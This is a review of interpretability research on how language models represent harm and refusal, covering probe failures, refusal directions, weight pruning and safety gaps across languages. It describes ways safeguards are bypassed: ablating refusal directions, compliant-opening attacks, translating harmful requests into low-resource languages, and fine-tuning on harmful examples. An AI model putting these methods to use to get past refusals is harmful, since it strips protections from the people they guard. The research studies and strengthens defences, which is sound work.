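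Part of the arrangement was already visible at the first checkpoint, before the model had learned anything. A random network has no information about how violence relates to crime, so the similarity between their directions must come from the prompts, which share words and sentence patterns. The directions also separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of about 0.9 or more near initialization. Maruyama and Pace therefore had a language model rewrite the test prompts with the same meaning but different vocabulary. On the rewritten prompts, the early AUC was only about 0.6 to 0.8, but it rose unevenly over training and was high in the finished model. Vocabulary thus explains most of the early separation, but the finished model can separate harmful from harmless prompts even when the vocabulary changes.

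They also steered the finished model with directions from six checkpoints. The earliest directions produced nonsense or failed to control refusal. Adding later ones could raise refusal to nearly 100%, but subtracting them lowered it only modestly from a baseline of about 32%. Shah and colleagues made their model safer by subtracting their main harm direction, which seems odd if pushing towards harm raises refusals. However, the sign of a direction obtained by decomposing a matrix is arbitrary, so theirs may have pointed towards harmlessness.

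### What a probe can learn instead of harm

The near-perfect scores at initialization are an example of a general problem. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate a malicious dataset from Alpaca in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were right at least 98.8% of the time on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On two other collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, probes trained on prompts from BeaverTails recognized between 10% and 43% of the requests as malicious, with about 30% on HarmBench in the better cases. Probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions recognized between 0% and 15%.

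For comparison, the researchers trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only counts of words and short word sequences. These were usually more than 95% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets. Because word counts are enough to pass this test, a probe's success on it is not evidence that the probe has found a concept of harm.

To find out what the probes had learned, they then had GPT-4o turn malicious prompts into harmless lookalikes, changing a question about making a bomb, for example, into one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the lookalikes as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded lookalikes from AdvBench and HarmBench to sound less like the original instructions, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also reacted to individual words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to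 kill a Python process.

A probe can miss harmful requests and flag harmless ones if its training prompts differ in style as well as harm. Suppose the first number in an activation represents harm and the second represents blunt phrasing. The harmful training prompts are all blunt demands and average (1, 5), while the harmless ones average (0, 0). The difference of means is (1, 5). Taking the dot product with this difference gives the harmful prompts an average score of 1 + 25 = 26 and the harmless ones 0, so a sensible threshold is 13. A harmful request in a different style, (1, 0), scores 1, so the probe classifies it as harmless. A harmless question in the blunt style, (0, 5), scores 25, so the probe classifies it as malicious.

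The same problem could explain the single dimension that Shah and colleagues found. A model could represent 55 unrelated kinds of harm along perpendicular axes, each with a strength of 1. If the harmful examples also shared a style of strength 5 that Alpaca lacks, the 55 difference-of-means directions would be nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 25/26. One component would hold 96% of their total squared length, for an effective rank of 1, even though the model had no general concept of harm. The highest-scoring words that Shah and colleagues list for their probes suggest that something like this happened. The probes for weapons and data theft both gave very high scores to "Talal", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the".

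The critique also has limits. Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed threshold, and a new dataset can shift every score to one side of that threshold. In the example above, the harmful request in a new style scores 1 and a harmless one in that style scores 0. The probe misses the harmful request but still ranks it above the harmless one, so its AUC would be 1. Results on the reworded lookalikes are also ambiguous, because a probe can call them harmless just for having an unfamiliar style.

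A failed probe does not mean that the model lacks the concept. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models correctly classified between 96.5% and 99.8% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, so they had information that the probes missed. However, the researchers did not report the same test on the lookalikes, so the models may also have relied partly on wording.

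Several controls would make a probe more convincing, the first being harmless examples that match the harmful ones in topic. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) derives its harmfulness directions by subtracting within pairs from JailbreakBench, which matches each of 100 harmful goals with a harmless one on the same topic. Averaging these differences gives the same result as subtracting one group's average from the other's, so the benefit comes from both groups having the same mix of topics, which prevents a direction from succeeding by detecting a topic such as chemistry.

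Phrasing needs the same control, with harmless prompts worded like harmful ones in both training and testing. A third control is for the token position where the reading is taken. Chang and colleagues took a harm direction from the last token of the instruction in their small models, but the identity of that token appeared to explain the readings in 71 of 75 pretraining runs. They could not tell what the direction measured in the other four, and they dropped it from their main comparison.

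Some evidence holds up under part of this scrutiny. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracks a harm signal through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. For harmful prompts, the signal stays near zero until about layer 8, climbs steadily through the middle layers and ends strongly positive, while for harmless prompts it has no consistent trend. The pattern held in four model families, for many kinds of harm, and when the prompts were paraphrased.

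Maruyama and Pace also tested their directions on Wang and colleagues' lookalikes. Near initialization, the directions barely separated malicious prompts from the harmless prompts that resembled them, with an AUC of about 0.5 to 0.7, but they improved over training. Because each direction came from one kind of harm and the test prompts covered harm in general, this is the best sign from probing that what a model learns about one kind of harm carries over to others. It does not show how close the directions for different kinds of harm are, because both this study and that of Shah and colleagues defined their directions against unmatched Alpaca prompts, which makes the directions look more alike than they are.

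### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares kinds of refusal, including some that have nothing to do with harm. The researchers assembled 11 sets of prompts from four benchmarks. Six cover safety or content-policy topics, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four contain requests that the model should decline because they require abilities it lacks, treat it as a person, omit necessary information or have no definite answer. The last contains harmless questions that sound dangerous. For each set, the researchers computed a difference-of-means direction at the token just before the reply.

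In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Sampling variation alone doesn't explain these differences, because directions from separate samples of the same set had an average similarity of at least 0.95. But the typical figure covers both harmful requests and merely confusing ones. The similarity between hate speech and crime was 0.917, not far below the 0.99 between repeated samples of either. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing abilities and unclear requests.

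Even within the safety cluster, the choice of benchmark seems to matter. The hate speech and crime sets came from the same benchmark. A general safety set from a second benchmark had a similarity of only 0.70 to hate speech, although one from a third reached 0.88. Subject matter is a less likely explanation for the differences. When the researchers sorted the prompts into 18 topics, every set covered many of them, and politics and law appeared in all 11 sets.

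When used for steering, the 11 directions had almost the same effect on whether Gemma refused. At high strength, each made it refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones. The directions differed in the reason Gemma gave. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person led it to answer that it was only an AI, and the direction from incomplete requests led it to answer that it didn't understand. The researchers also rewrote the prompts behind some directions to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. Gemma had declined a question about human taxidermy on ethical and legal grounds, but when steered with a direction rebuilt from the rewritten prompts, it replied that an AI cannot perform taxidermy. Across the test set, the change was only partial.

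The directions work in a similar way, but they are not equally potent. Their effects were nearly identical partly because the steering was strong and refusal cannot rise above 100%. At less than a third of that strength, Gemma refused 82% of harmless prompts with the direction for professional advice, 66% with the one for crime, and 38% with the one for incomplete requests. In Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete requests raised refusal to only about 50% even at the highest strength.

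Some of the differences returned when the researchers ablated a single safety direction. Refusals of hate speech, crime and other policy violations mostly fell close to zero. Refusals in the four prompt sets without a safety reason survived more often, at rates from 11% to 49% across three models and usually above 30%. Llama-3-8B was a partial exception, since it still refused 43% of the prompts in one safety set. For the most part, one direction controlled refusals of many kinds of harm, while refusals without a safety reason depended partly on something else.

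In a second ablation test, the researchers ablated each of the 11 directions in turn and counted how many refusals stopped across all the sets. In Gemma, no direction stopped more than 15%, but the result depended heavily on which prompts were used to compute the direction. The direction for the general safety set stopped 1.8% of refusals, while one from a different selection of prompts in the same benchmark stopped 76%. Directions that drew evenly on all 11 sets averaged 35% to 46% across the three models. The paper's summary gives 70% to 87% for such a mixture, but those figures match the best of several mixtures tried on each model. A direction that fails to transfer may therefore be a poor estimate of something the sets share, rather than evidence of separate mechanisms.

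To look for what they share, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to split Gemma's activations into 16,384 features. For each set, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Roughly 880 of the top 1,000 were the same in all 11 sets. The rest were more specialized, including features for harassment, help with crimes, and requests to transcribe audio. Steering with ten top features from a set also raised refusals, much more than steering with random features did.

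The overlap of 880 may overstate the size of the shared core. A feature that is never active scores zero in every set, so a list of 1,000 could include many features tied at zero. All the comparisons also used much the same harmless prompts. The researchers had a language model label the features, and its labels changed with the data. One feature appeared to detect requests for malware and doxxing in prompts about crime, but requests to translate attached media in prompts about missing abilities. Some shared features may therefore not represent harm as such.

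### Deleting the weights behind harmful answers

A different approach is to look for shared machinery in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Orgad and colleagues first disabled a model's refusals and collected its answers to harmful requests. They measured how unlikely the model found each answer with the loss L = −log p(answer | request), then scored each weight W by

I = W · ∂L/∂W

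where ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by about −I. If W is 0.5 and the rate is −0.2, then I is −0.1, and removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer less likely. Weights with strongly negative average scores therefore help to produce harmful answers.

Many of those weights might also be needed for ordinary work, so the researchers computed a second set of scores on harmless Alpaca tasks, this time ignoring the sign, and spared every weight that ranked high there. They pruned the rest of the top-scoring harmful weights, meaning they set them to zero. This removed roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

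A pruned model might give fewer harmful answers only because it refuses more, so the researchers also disabled the models' refusals and started their answers with a compliant opening. An automated grader scored the harmful detail in the answers from 0 to 1. On held-out requests, pruning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score under this combined attack from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen2.5 models scored 0.13 with 14 billion parameters and 0.46 with 32 billion. With only the compliant opening, pruning lowered Llama's score on another set of requests from 0.55 to 0.04. When pruned models couldn't refuse, they often produced repetitive nonsense. Their general abilities were mostly preserved, with the largest loss in following instructions.

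To test whether different kinds of harm share these weights, the researchers used examples of one kind to choose which weights to prune, then measured the effect on another kind. They first removed any example that belonged to both. When testing whether pruning for malware affected privacy harms, for instance, they excluded requests for malware that steals personal data. In almost every pairing, pruning for one kind of harm substantially reduced harmful answers of the other kind, even for pairs as different as malware and hate speech. The weights for different harms also overlapped considerably, but they barely overlapped with the weights for answering trivia questions.

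Three controls support the result. Deleting the same number of random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model had almost no effect. Deleting the next-highest-scoring weights helped less than deleting the top ones, especially under the strongest attack. When the researchers used the same method to remove factual knowledge, the ability to give harmful answers declined roughly along with it, so the method does not find a neatly separable set of weights for every ability.

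It is less clear whether these weights have harm in common. After pruning, Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, so the weights may support answering anything close to what the model has learned to refuse. Evidence from the training of OLMo 3 7B also suggests this. The researchers pruned successive checkpoints and measured how much they could reduce harmfulness while losing at most 10 percentage points of accuracy on trivia.

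| OLMo 3 7B checkpoint | Reduction with a compliant opening | Reduction with refusals also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of pretraining | 47.1% | not tested |
| Second stage (mid-training) | 54.7% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference training | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning mostly made the model refuse more, and the effect shrank when the model could not refuse. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, pruning damaged the model's underlying ability to write harmful answers. With refusals disabled, pruning reduced harmful output by only 39.7% in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training. Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training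 probably concentrates the ability to produce harmful answers in a small, separable set of weights. They acknowledge that each later checkpoint has also had more training overall, so identifying the cause would take a controlled experiment. If their conclusion is right, safety training is largely why different kinds of harm depend on the same weights.

Pruned models could still recognize harm. The researchers asked them whether requests were harmful, supplying a neutral opening because the models otherwise tended to refuse to answer. Llama classified essentially all the harmful requests as harmful, as before, but also 32% of the harmless ones, up from 2%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen classified 90% of the harmful requests as harmful, down from 99%, and 8% of the harmless ones. Both could still explain why requests were harmful, though slightly less well than before. Recognizing harm and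 writing harmful text thus depend on largely different weights.

This shows that the pruned weights are necessary for much of the model's harmful output, but not that they are sufficient. When the researchers kept only those weights and set the others to zero, the model collapsed. Pruning also did not erase the knowledge behind that output. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples restored much of the model's ability to answer harmful requests, although some of the answers had the form of harmful instructions without the useful content.

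The transfer between kinds of harm also concerns writing harmful answers, not recognizing harmful requests. In Llama, the researchers could not remove recognition without ruining the model's general abilities. In Qwen they could, and the model then answered no to nearly every request, harmful or not. It could still explain very well why harmful requests were harmful, so the researchers had probably removed the link between that knowledge and the model's yes-or-no answers.

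### How many directions can act as one control

Distinct directions and a single control are compatible. Suppose an activation has a component r that drives refusal, along with components a and b that are specific to two kinds of request. Let r, a and b have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. If requests of each kind activate r and their own component equally, the two difference-of-means directions are

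d₁ = (r + a)/√2 and d₂ = (r + b)/√2

The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the middle of the typical range reported in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Steering along either with strength λ adds the same amount, λ/√2, to the refusal component, so both have the same effect on whether the model refuses. However, a and b can still change the reason it gives.

Ablating d₁ affects the two kinds of request differently. The first kind has activation 4r + 4a, which lies entirely along d₁, so ablation reduces it to zero. The second kind has activation 4r + 4b, and ablation subtracts 2r + 2a from it, leaving 2r − 2a + 4b. Half of the refusal component remains, which may or may not be enough for the model to refuse. This example matches the experiments, in which steering had similar effects along every direction, and ablating the safety direction left a substantial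 share of the other refusals in place. Real models are more complicated because later layers can mix the components, and the refusal cones described earlier suggest that r may itself be several directions.

The angle between two directions is a poor guide to whether both separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* derives harm directions in two ways, one from the last token and one from the strongest activations across the prompt. Some of these directions were nearly perpendicular, yet each still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 when the researchers applied it to the type of activations used to derive the other. This can happen when harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in several ways, because a direction that captures any one of the differences will separate them.

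Like the original refusal direction, the shared component may not represent harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* measures activations just before the reply, and some of its 11 sets contain nothing harmful, so all 11 are more likely to have refusal in common than harm. The researchers suggest repeating the analysis at the end of the user's request, where earlier work found a judgement of harm separate from the decision to refuse. A component shared there by the different harms, but not by incomplete and impossible requests, would be much stronger evidence for a general concept of harm.

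## Why safety weakens in some languages

Changing the language of a request is a cleaner test than changing the kind of harm, because a good translation keeps the meaning and replaces almost all the words. Models have long done badly on this test. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4 would answer harmful English requests once they were translated into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Other researchers found that unsafe answers were more common in languages with less training text, and that fine-tuning in several languages did not close the gap.

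### The size of the gap

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured the gap in three open models and 23 languages. It grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages, such as English and Japanese, each make up more than 1% of the archive. Seven medium-resource languages, such as Korean and Hindi, each make up between 0.1% and 1%. The six low-resource languages, each below 0.1%, are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

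The prompts came from PolyRefuse, a dataset introduced in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. It takes harmful English prompts from standard test sets and harmless ones from Alpaca, and adds machine translations into 13 languages. Aziz and colleagues added nine more languages in the same way.

| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, medium-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource |
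|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.9% |

The resources available in a language don't fully explain how often models refuse harmful requests in it. Llama refused only 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese and 50.5% in Korean, but 75.2% in Greek, a lower-resource language. Models also differed within the same language. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests and Qwen refused 22.9%. In a few cases, refusal barely depended on whether the request was harmful. Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones in Amharic, and 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones in Yoruba.

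The true refusal rates are probably a little lower than reported. GPT-4o-mini labeled which answers were refusals, and when people checked 600 of its labels in the low-resource languages, they agreed with 92.5%. Most of the disagreements were over answers that GPT-4o-mini had wrongly labeled as refusals.

These are small models from 2024. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the much newer Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 notes that output quality varies by language. It puts its multilingual tests with the capability results, and the headings for its harmful-request tests separate single messages from longer conversations. The results by language in the rest of this section all come from older models, so the gap in the newest ones could be quite different.

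### One refusal direction for many languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* tests whether the refusal direction found in English also controls refusal in other languages. Ablating it made models comply with harmful requests in every safety-aligned language, meaning one in which they had previously refused reliably. Directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, and the share of harmful requests that models did not refuse was near or above 90% across these languages. Adding a direction instead brought that share close to zero in most of them.

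Ablating a direction found in German prompts also affected refusal in Chinese, so the control over refusal seems to be largely shared across languages. That alone does not establish a shared concept of harm.

Yoruba was the exception. Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful Yoruba requests before any intervention. Adding the English direction to Gemma only lowered its Yoruba compliance from 58% to 28%, and directions taken from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly.

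To explain why translated requests get through at all, the researchers looked at how well a model's activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They used the silhouette score. If a is a prompt's average distance to the other prompts in its group and b is its average distance to the prompts in the other group, its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average score over all prompts is near 1 when harmful and harmless prompts form two tight, distant groups, and near 0 when the groups overlap. English scored between 0.31 and 0.50 in the three models, while German, Thai, Chinese and Yoruba scored between 0.20 and 0.32. The harmful prompts that the models failed to refuse lay between the two groups. The researchers concluded that the refusal direction is the same across languages, but that models often fail to separate harmful from harmless prompts outside English.

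The researchers' own results for Yoruba don't fit this explanation well. Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, yet its silhouette score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22). Qwen shows the same reversal. The researchers attribute this to the harmful Yoruba prompts being tightly clustered, which raises the score without moving those prompts away from the harmless ones. That may be right, but then the score is a poor measure for explaining why safety weakens in some languages.

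### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova (2026) points out in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in the original PolyRefuse. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiments on one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

In Bashkir and Tajik the model complied with most harmful requests to begin with, so ablation could not raise compliance by much. Ivanova therefore reports a normalized effect, the share of the remaining refusals that ablation removes:

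Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

For example, ablating the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 0.879 to 0.977, which gives Δ = 0.098/0.121 = 0.81. The table shows compliance in each language, with Δ in brackets.

| Direction ablated | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
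| From English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| From Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| From Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| From Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |
| Silhouette score | 0.356 | 0.169 | 0.046 | 0.065 |

The English direction works in all four languages, but not equally well. Adding it lowered compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik prompts work much less well, even in their own languages, and Ivanova concludes that they don't reliably control refusal in any of the languages.

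The Tajik direction must contain some of what controls refusal, because ablating it nearly tripled compliance in Belarusian and removed 30% of refusals in English. The large negative values in the Bashkir row need caution, because they are changes relative to the few refusals the model made in Bashkir and Tajik before ablation.

A direction estimated from these languages might be inaccurate for practical reasons. The PolyRefuse method discards harmful prompts that the model shows no tendency to refuse, then averages the rest. In a language where the model refuses only about a tenth of harmful prompts, few may remain. The choice of layer also matters. At layer 30, where Ivanova took the English direction, the Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to it. The two were most alike around layers 35 to 40, while the Tajik direction best matched the English one around layers 20 to 25. The difficulty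 in these languages is mostly in finding the direction, and much less in using one found in another language.

### Scores that fall short of refusal

Aziz and colleagues suspected that models have a usable signal of harm even in low-resource languages. They computed one difference-of-means direction from all ten high-resource languages, at the last token of the prompt and at the layer where ablating it stopped most refusals. They used this direction to score prompts in all 23 languages. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, and even the lowest AUCs for low-resource languages were far above chance. Several combinations of model and language had a high AUC but a low refusal rate.

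Harmful prompts in low-resource languages, however, scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages. If the model refuses only prompts that score above a certain threshold, many of these would fall below it while still scoring higher than harmless prompts in the same language.

In an invented example, a model refuses any prompt that scores above 5.5. We give it four harmful and four harmless prompts in each of three languages: English, language A and language B. Scores are lower in language A than in English, and in language B the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap.

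| Invented example | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of harmful prompts | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 2, 4, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Scores of harmless prompts | 0, 1, 2, 3 | −1, 0, 1, 3 | −1, 1, 3, 5 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Harmful prompts refused at 5.5 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Harmful prompts refused at 3.5 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Harmless prompts refused at 3.5 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

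In language A, the harmful prompt ranks above the harmless one in 15 of the 16 possible pairs, which gives the AUC of 0.94. Measuring only refusals would give the same 25% in languages A and B. But lowering the threshold to 3.5 fixes most of the problem in A without any needless refusals, while in B it catches fewer harmful prompts than in A and blocks a harmless one. Raising every score by 2 and keeping the old threshold would have the same effect, and steering roughly does this.

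A real model has no single explicit threshold, but an experiment on Qwen fits the idea. When Aziz and colleagues added the direction to Qwen's activations, the model refused more harmful requests in low-resource languages. They had to add more of it for refusals to peak in these languages than in high-resource ones.

A mismatch between the harmful and harmless prompts weakens the conclusion that the model represents the harm but fails to act on it. As in several of the probe studies, the harmless prompts come from Alpaca and differ from the harmful ones in topic and style. Translation preserves these differences, and the score could be partly picking them up, so its AUC of 0.85 is an upper estimate of how well it detects harm.

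The other problem is where the vector was measured. Aziz and colleagues call it a harmfulness direction, but they took it from the last token of the prompt, where *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that activations group by whether the model is about to refuse. They also chose the vector's layer by its effect on refusals. The vector may therefore be closer to a refusal direction, in which case a low score means that the model has only a weak tendency to refuse. That would still be informative, since even harmful prompts that the model doesn't refuse would produce a stronger tendency than harmless ones. But it would not show whether the model fails to recognise harm or recognises it and fails to refuse. Measuring at the last token of the user's text, in the same languages, would help to distinguish the two.

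### Recalibrating refusal

If the signal is present but too low, correcting for the shift should restore refusals without retraining. Aziz and colleagues tested this with a switch that pushes the model towards or away from refusal, depending on the prompt.

The researchers first computed a direction for each high-resource language and condensed these into ten dimensions. They trained a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts in those dimensions, then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. If the classifier judged a prompt harmful, they added the pooled direction to the activations; otherwise, they removed it. They set the strength of the addition to the gap between the upper quartile of harmful scores and the lower quartile of harmless scores in the high-resource languages, so it needed no tuning for each language.

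For comparison, they gave the same data to two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer. The table gives averages over the three models and six low-resource languages. The last column shows justified refusals minus needless ones.

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
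| New method, no target-language examples | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| New method, 64 target-language examples | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

The new method had the largest difference in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language. CAST did no better on this measure than leaving the models alone, and AdaSteer made them refuse almost indiscriminately. The version of the new method without target-language examples is the most relevant to whether the concept is shared, because it relies entirely on high-resource languages. It raised the difference from 15.3 to 38.6 in Qwen and from 60.1 to 75.6 in Gemma, but lowered it from 26.6 to 19.0 in Llama, where only adding target-language examples brought an improvement, to 41.5. The signal carried over to the new languages in all three models, but Llama needed a different threshold in those languages.

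The method still left about a third of harmful requests unrefused, and the reasons differed by model. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had wrongly judged harmless. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the classifier had judged correctly but where the push towards refusal was not enough. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two kinds. In the most extreme case, Qwen in Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful prompts, but 52.1% of all harmful prompts triggered the push and still were not refused. A misplaced threshold in the classifier cannot explain those failures. Perhaps the push was too weak for Amharic, or refusal there also depends on something outside this direction.

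Aziz and colleagues also tried the method on IndoSafety, a set of harmful prompts that native speakers wrote or corrected in Indonesian, Javanese and related languages. Refusals rose from 6.0% to 68.1% in Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% in Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% in Llama. Pushing every harmful prompt towards refusal, without using the classifier, raised these final rates by only another 2 to 4 points. These gains are evidence that the result doesn't depend on machine translation, although the harmless prompts for training and testing the classifier still came from PolyRefuse.

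The researchers' claim that the method preserved the models' abilities is less convincing. They base it on a multilingual knowledge test, where accuracy barely changed in four of the languages. But the models had little accuracy to lose, because they scored between 23.0% and 34.5% before the intervention, and guessing gives 25% on questions with four options. The low scores also raise the possibility that the models understood little in these languages, which the experiments did not examine directly.

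### How much the three studies disagree

Aziz and colleagues tested the same three models that *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* used for its separation scores, with prompts from the same dataset, so differences between models do not explain the dispute. Ivanova used a larger Qwen model.

Only Yoruba appears in all three studies as a low-resource language, and even the refusal rate measured for Yoruba depends on which model judges the answers. The original PolyRefuse experiments translated answers back into English and judged them with WildGuard, a safety classifier. Its results imply that Gemma refused 43% of harmful Yoruba requests. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the figure is 67%.

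Much of the apparent conflict comes from the measures, because the same activations can be poorly separated by silhouette score and well separated by AUC. A silhouette score uses distances across all the dimensions of the activations, most of which have nothing to do with harm, while the AUC uses only position along one chosen line. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two harmful prompts are at (3, 10) and (3, −10) and two harmless ones are at (0, 10) and (0, −10). The first coordinate separates the groups perfectly, so its AUC is 1. But each prompt is 20 away from the other prompt in its group and on average only 11.6 away from the prompts in the other group, which gives a silhouette score of −0.42.

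The underlying observations also agree. The original study found harmful prompts lying between the two groups, which matches the middling scores that Aziz and colleagues found along the line joining those groups. In the original study, subtracting the average difference between successful and refused harmful prompts made models refuse at least 75% of the requests that had previously got through. This too suggests a shift more than a missing signal, although that test did not include Yoruba. Ivanova's failed directions came from Bashkir and Tajik. Applying a direction from high-resource languages to low-resource ones, as Aziz and colleagues did, also worked in Ivanova's experiments.

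Researchers still disagree about how often the signal is too poor for any threshold to work. It may be too poor for Qwen2.5-14B in Bashkir, where the silhouette score is 0.046, but Ivanova did not report an AUC that would settle the question.

### Misunderstanding that looks like safety, or like danger

None of these experiments checks whether the model understood each request, and comprehension failures affect the results differently depending on what researchers count. Suppose a model understands half of all harmful requests, refuses 90% of those, and gives harmful answers to the other 10%. It responds with irrelevant text to the requests it doesn't understand. Researchers who count every response except a refusal as compliance would report 55% compliance, while those who count only harmful answers would report 5% and consider the model very safe.

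Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured whether models understood harmful requests separately from how they responded to them. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests in English and six other languages. Each request came with a link to a web page that would help with the harmful task, and the model decided whether to fetch the page before it answered. In a separate test without the page, the researchers asked the models to summarize each request in English and label it harmful or safe. GPT-4o judged whether the summary captured the request's goal.

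| Language of the request | Four open models, 3–14B | Two open models, 27–31B | Four commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Chinese | 93.6% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Hindi | 82.3% | 95.1% | 97.8% |
| Haitian Creole | 48.4% | 83.4% | 91.8% |
| Swahili | 44.0% | 78.2% | 90.8% |
| Lao | 27.1% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| Igbo | 10.0% | 60.1% | 73.5% |

The small models appear safer in lower-resource languages because they often fail to understand the task. Their rate of harmful answers after fetching the page fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the four lower-resource languages. Refusals stayed near 25% of answers, while the share of answers that failed to address the task rose from an estimated 8.2% to 22.0%. In an automated audit of the harmless answers, 70.1% of those in English were real refusals, compared with 27.3% of those in Igbo.

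Two models from the earlier studies were also tested for comprehension. Qwen2.5-14B, the model that Ivanova tested, captured the goal of only 8.8% of Igbo requests. Nobody tested it this way in Bashkir or Tajik, but its 88% and 92% compliance in those languages may include many answers to requests that it misread. Llama-3.1-8B captured 75.9% of goals in Swahili, and Aziz and colleagues found that it refused 92.7% of harmful requests in English. If it refused the same share of the Swahili requests it understood, and none of the others, it would refuse about 70%. It actually refused 38.6%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts, but incomprehension seems to explain less than half of the drop in refusals from English to Swahili.

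When the open models understood a request, they recognized harm about as often as in English. The small models labelled 67.0% of understood requests as harmful in English and between 57.9% and 71.7% in the lower-resource languages. The two larger models labelled 80.7% as harmful in English and between 73.6% and 82.7% in the lower-resource languages. The models were asked directly whether requests were harmful, which is easier than noticing harm unprompted, and writing an English summary may have helped them. Still, these results suggest that the models' judgement of harm is available across languages, at least when they are asked for it.

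The commercial models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4) provide the clearest sign that refusal itself weakens. Nawal and colleagues compared how often these models gave harmful answers to the same requests in English and in translation, counting only requests the models had understood and excluding copyright cases. The rate rose from 55.5% in English to 67.8% in Chinese and Hindi, and from 47.8% in English to 67.1% in the four lower-resource languages. Claude Sonnet 4 identified the goal of 99.3% of the Chinese requests and labelled 94.2% of them harmful, close to its 98.6% in English. But after fetching the page, it gave harmful answers 48.5% of the time in Chinese and 21.4% in English.

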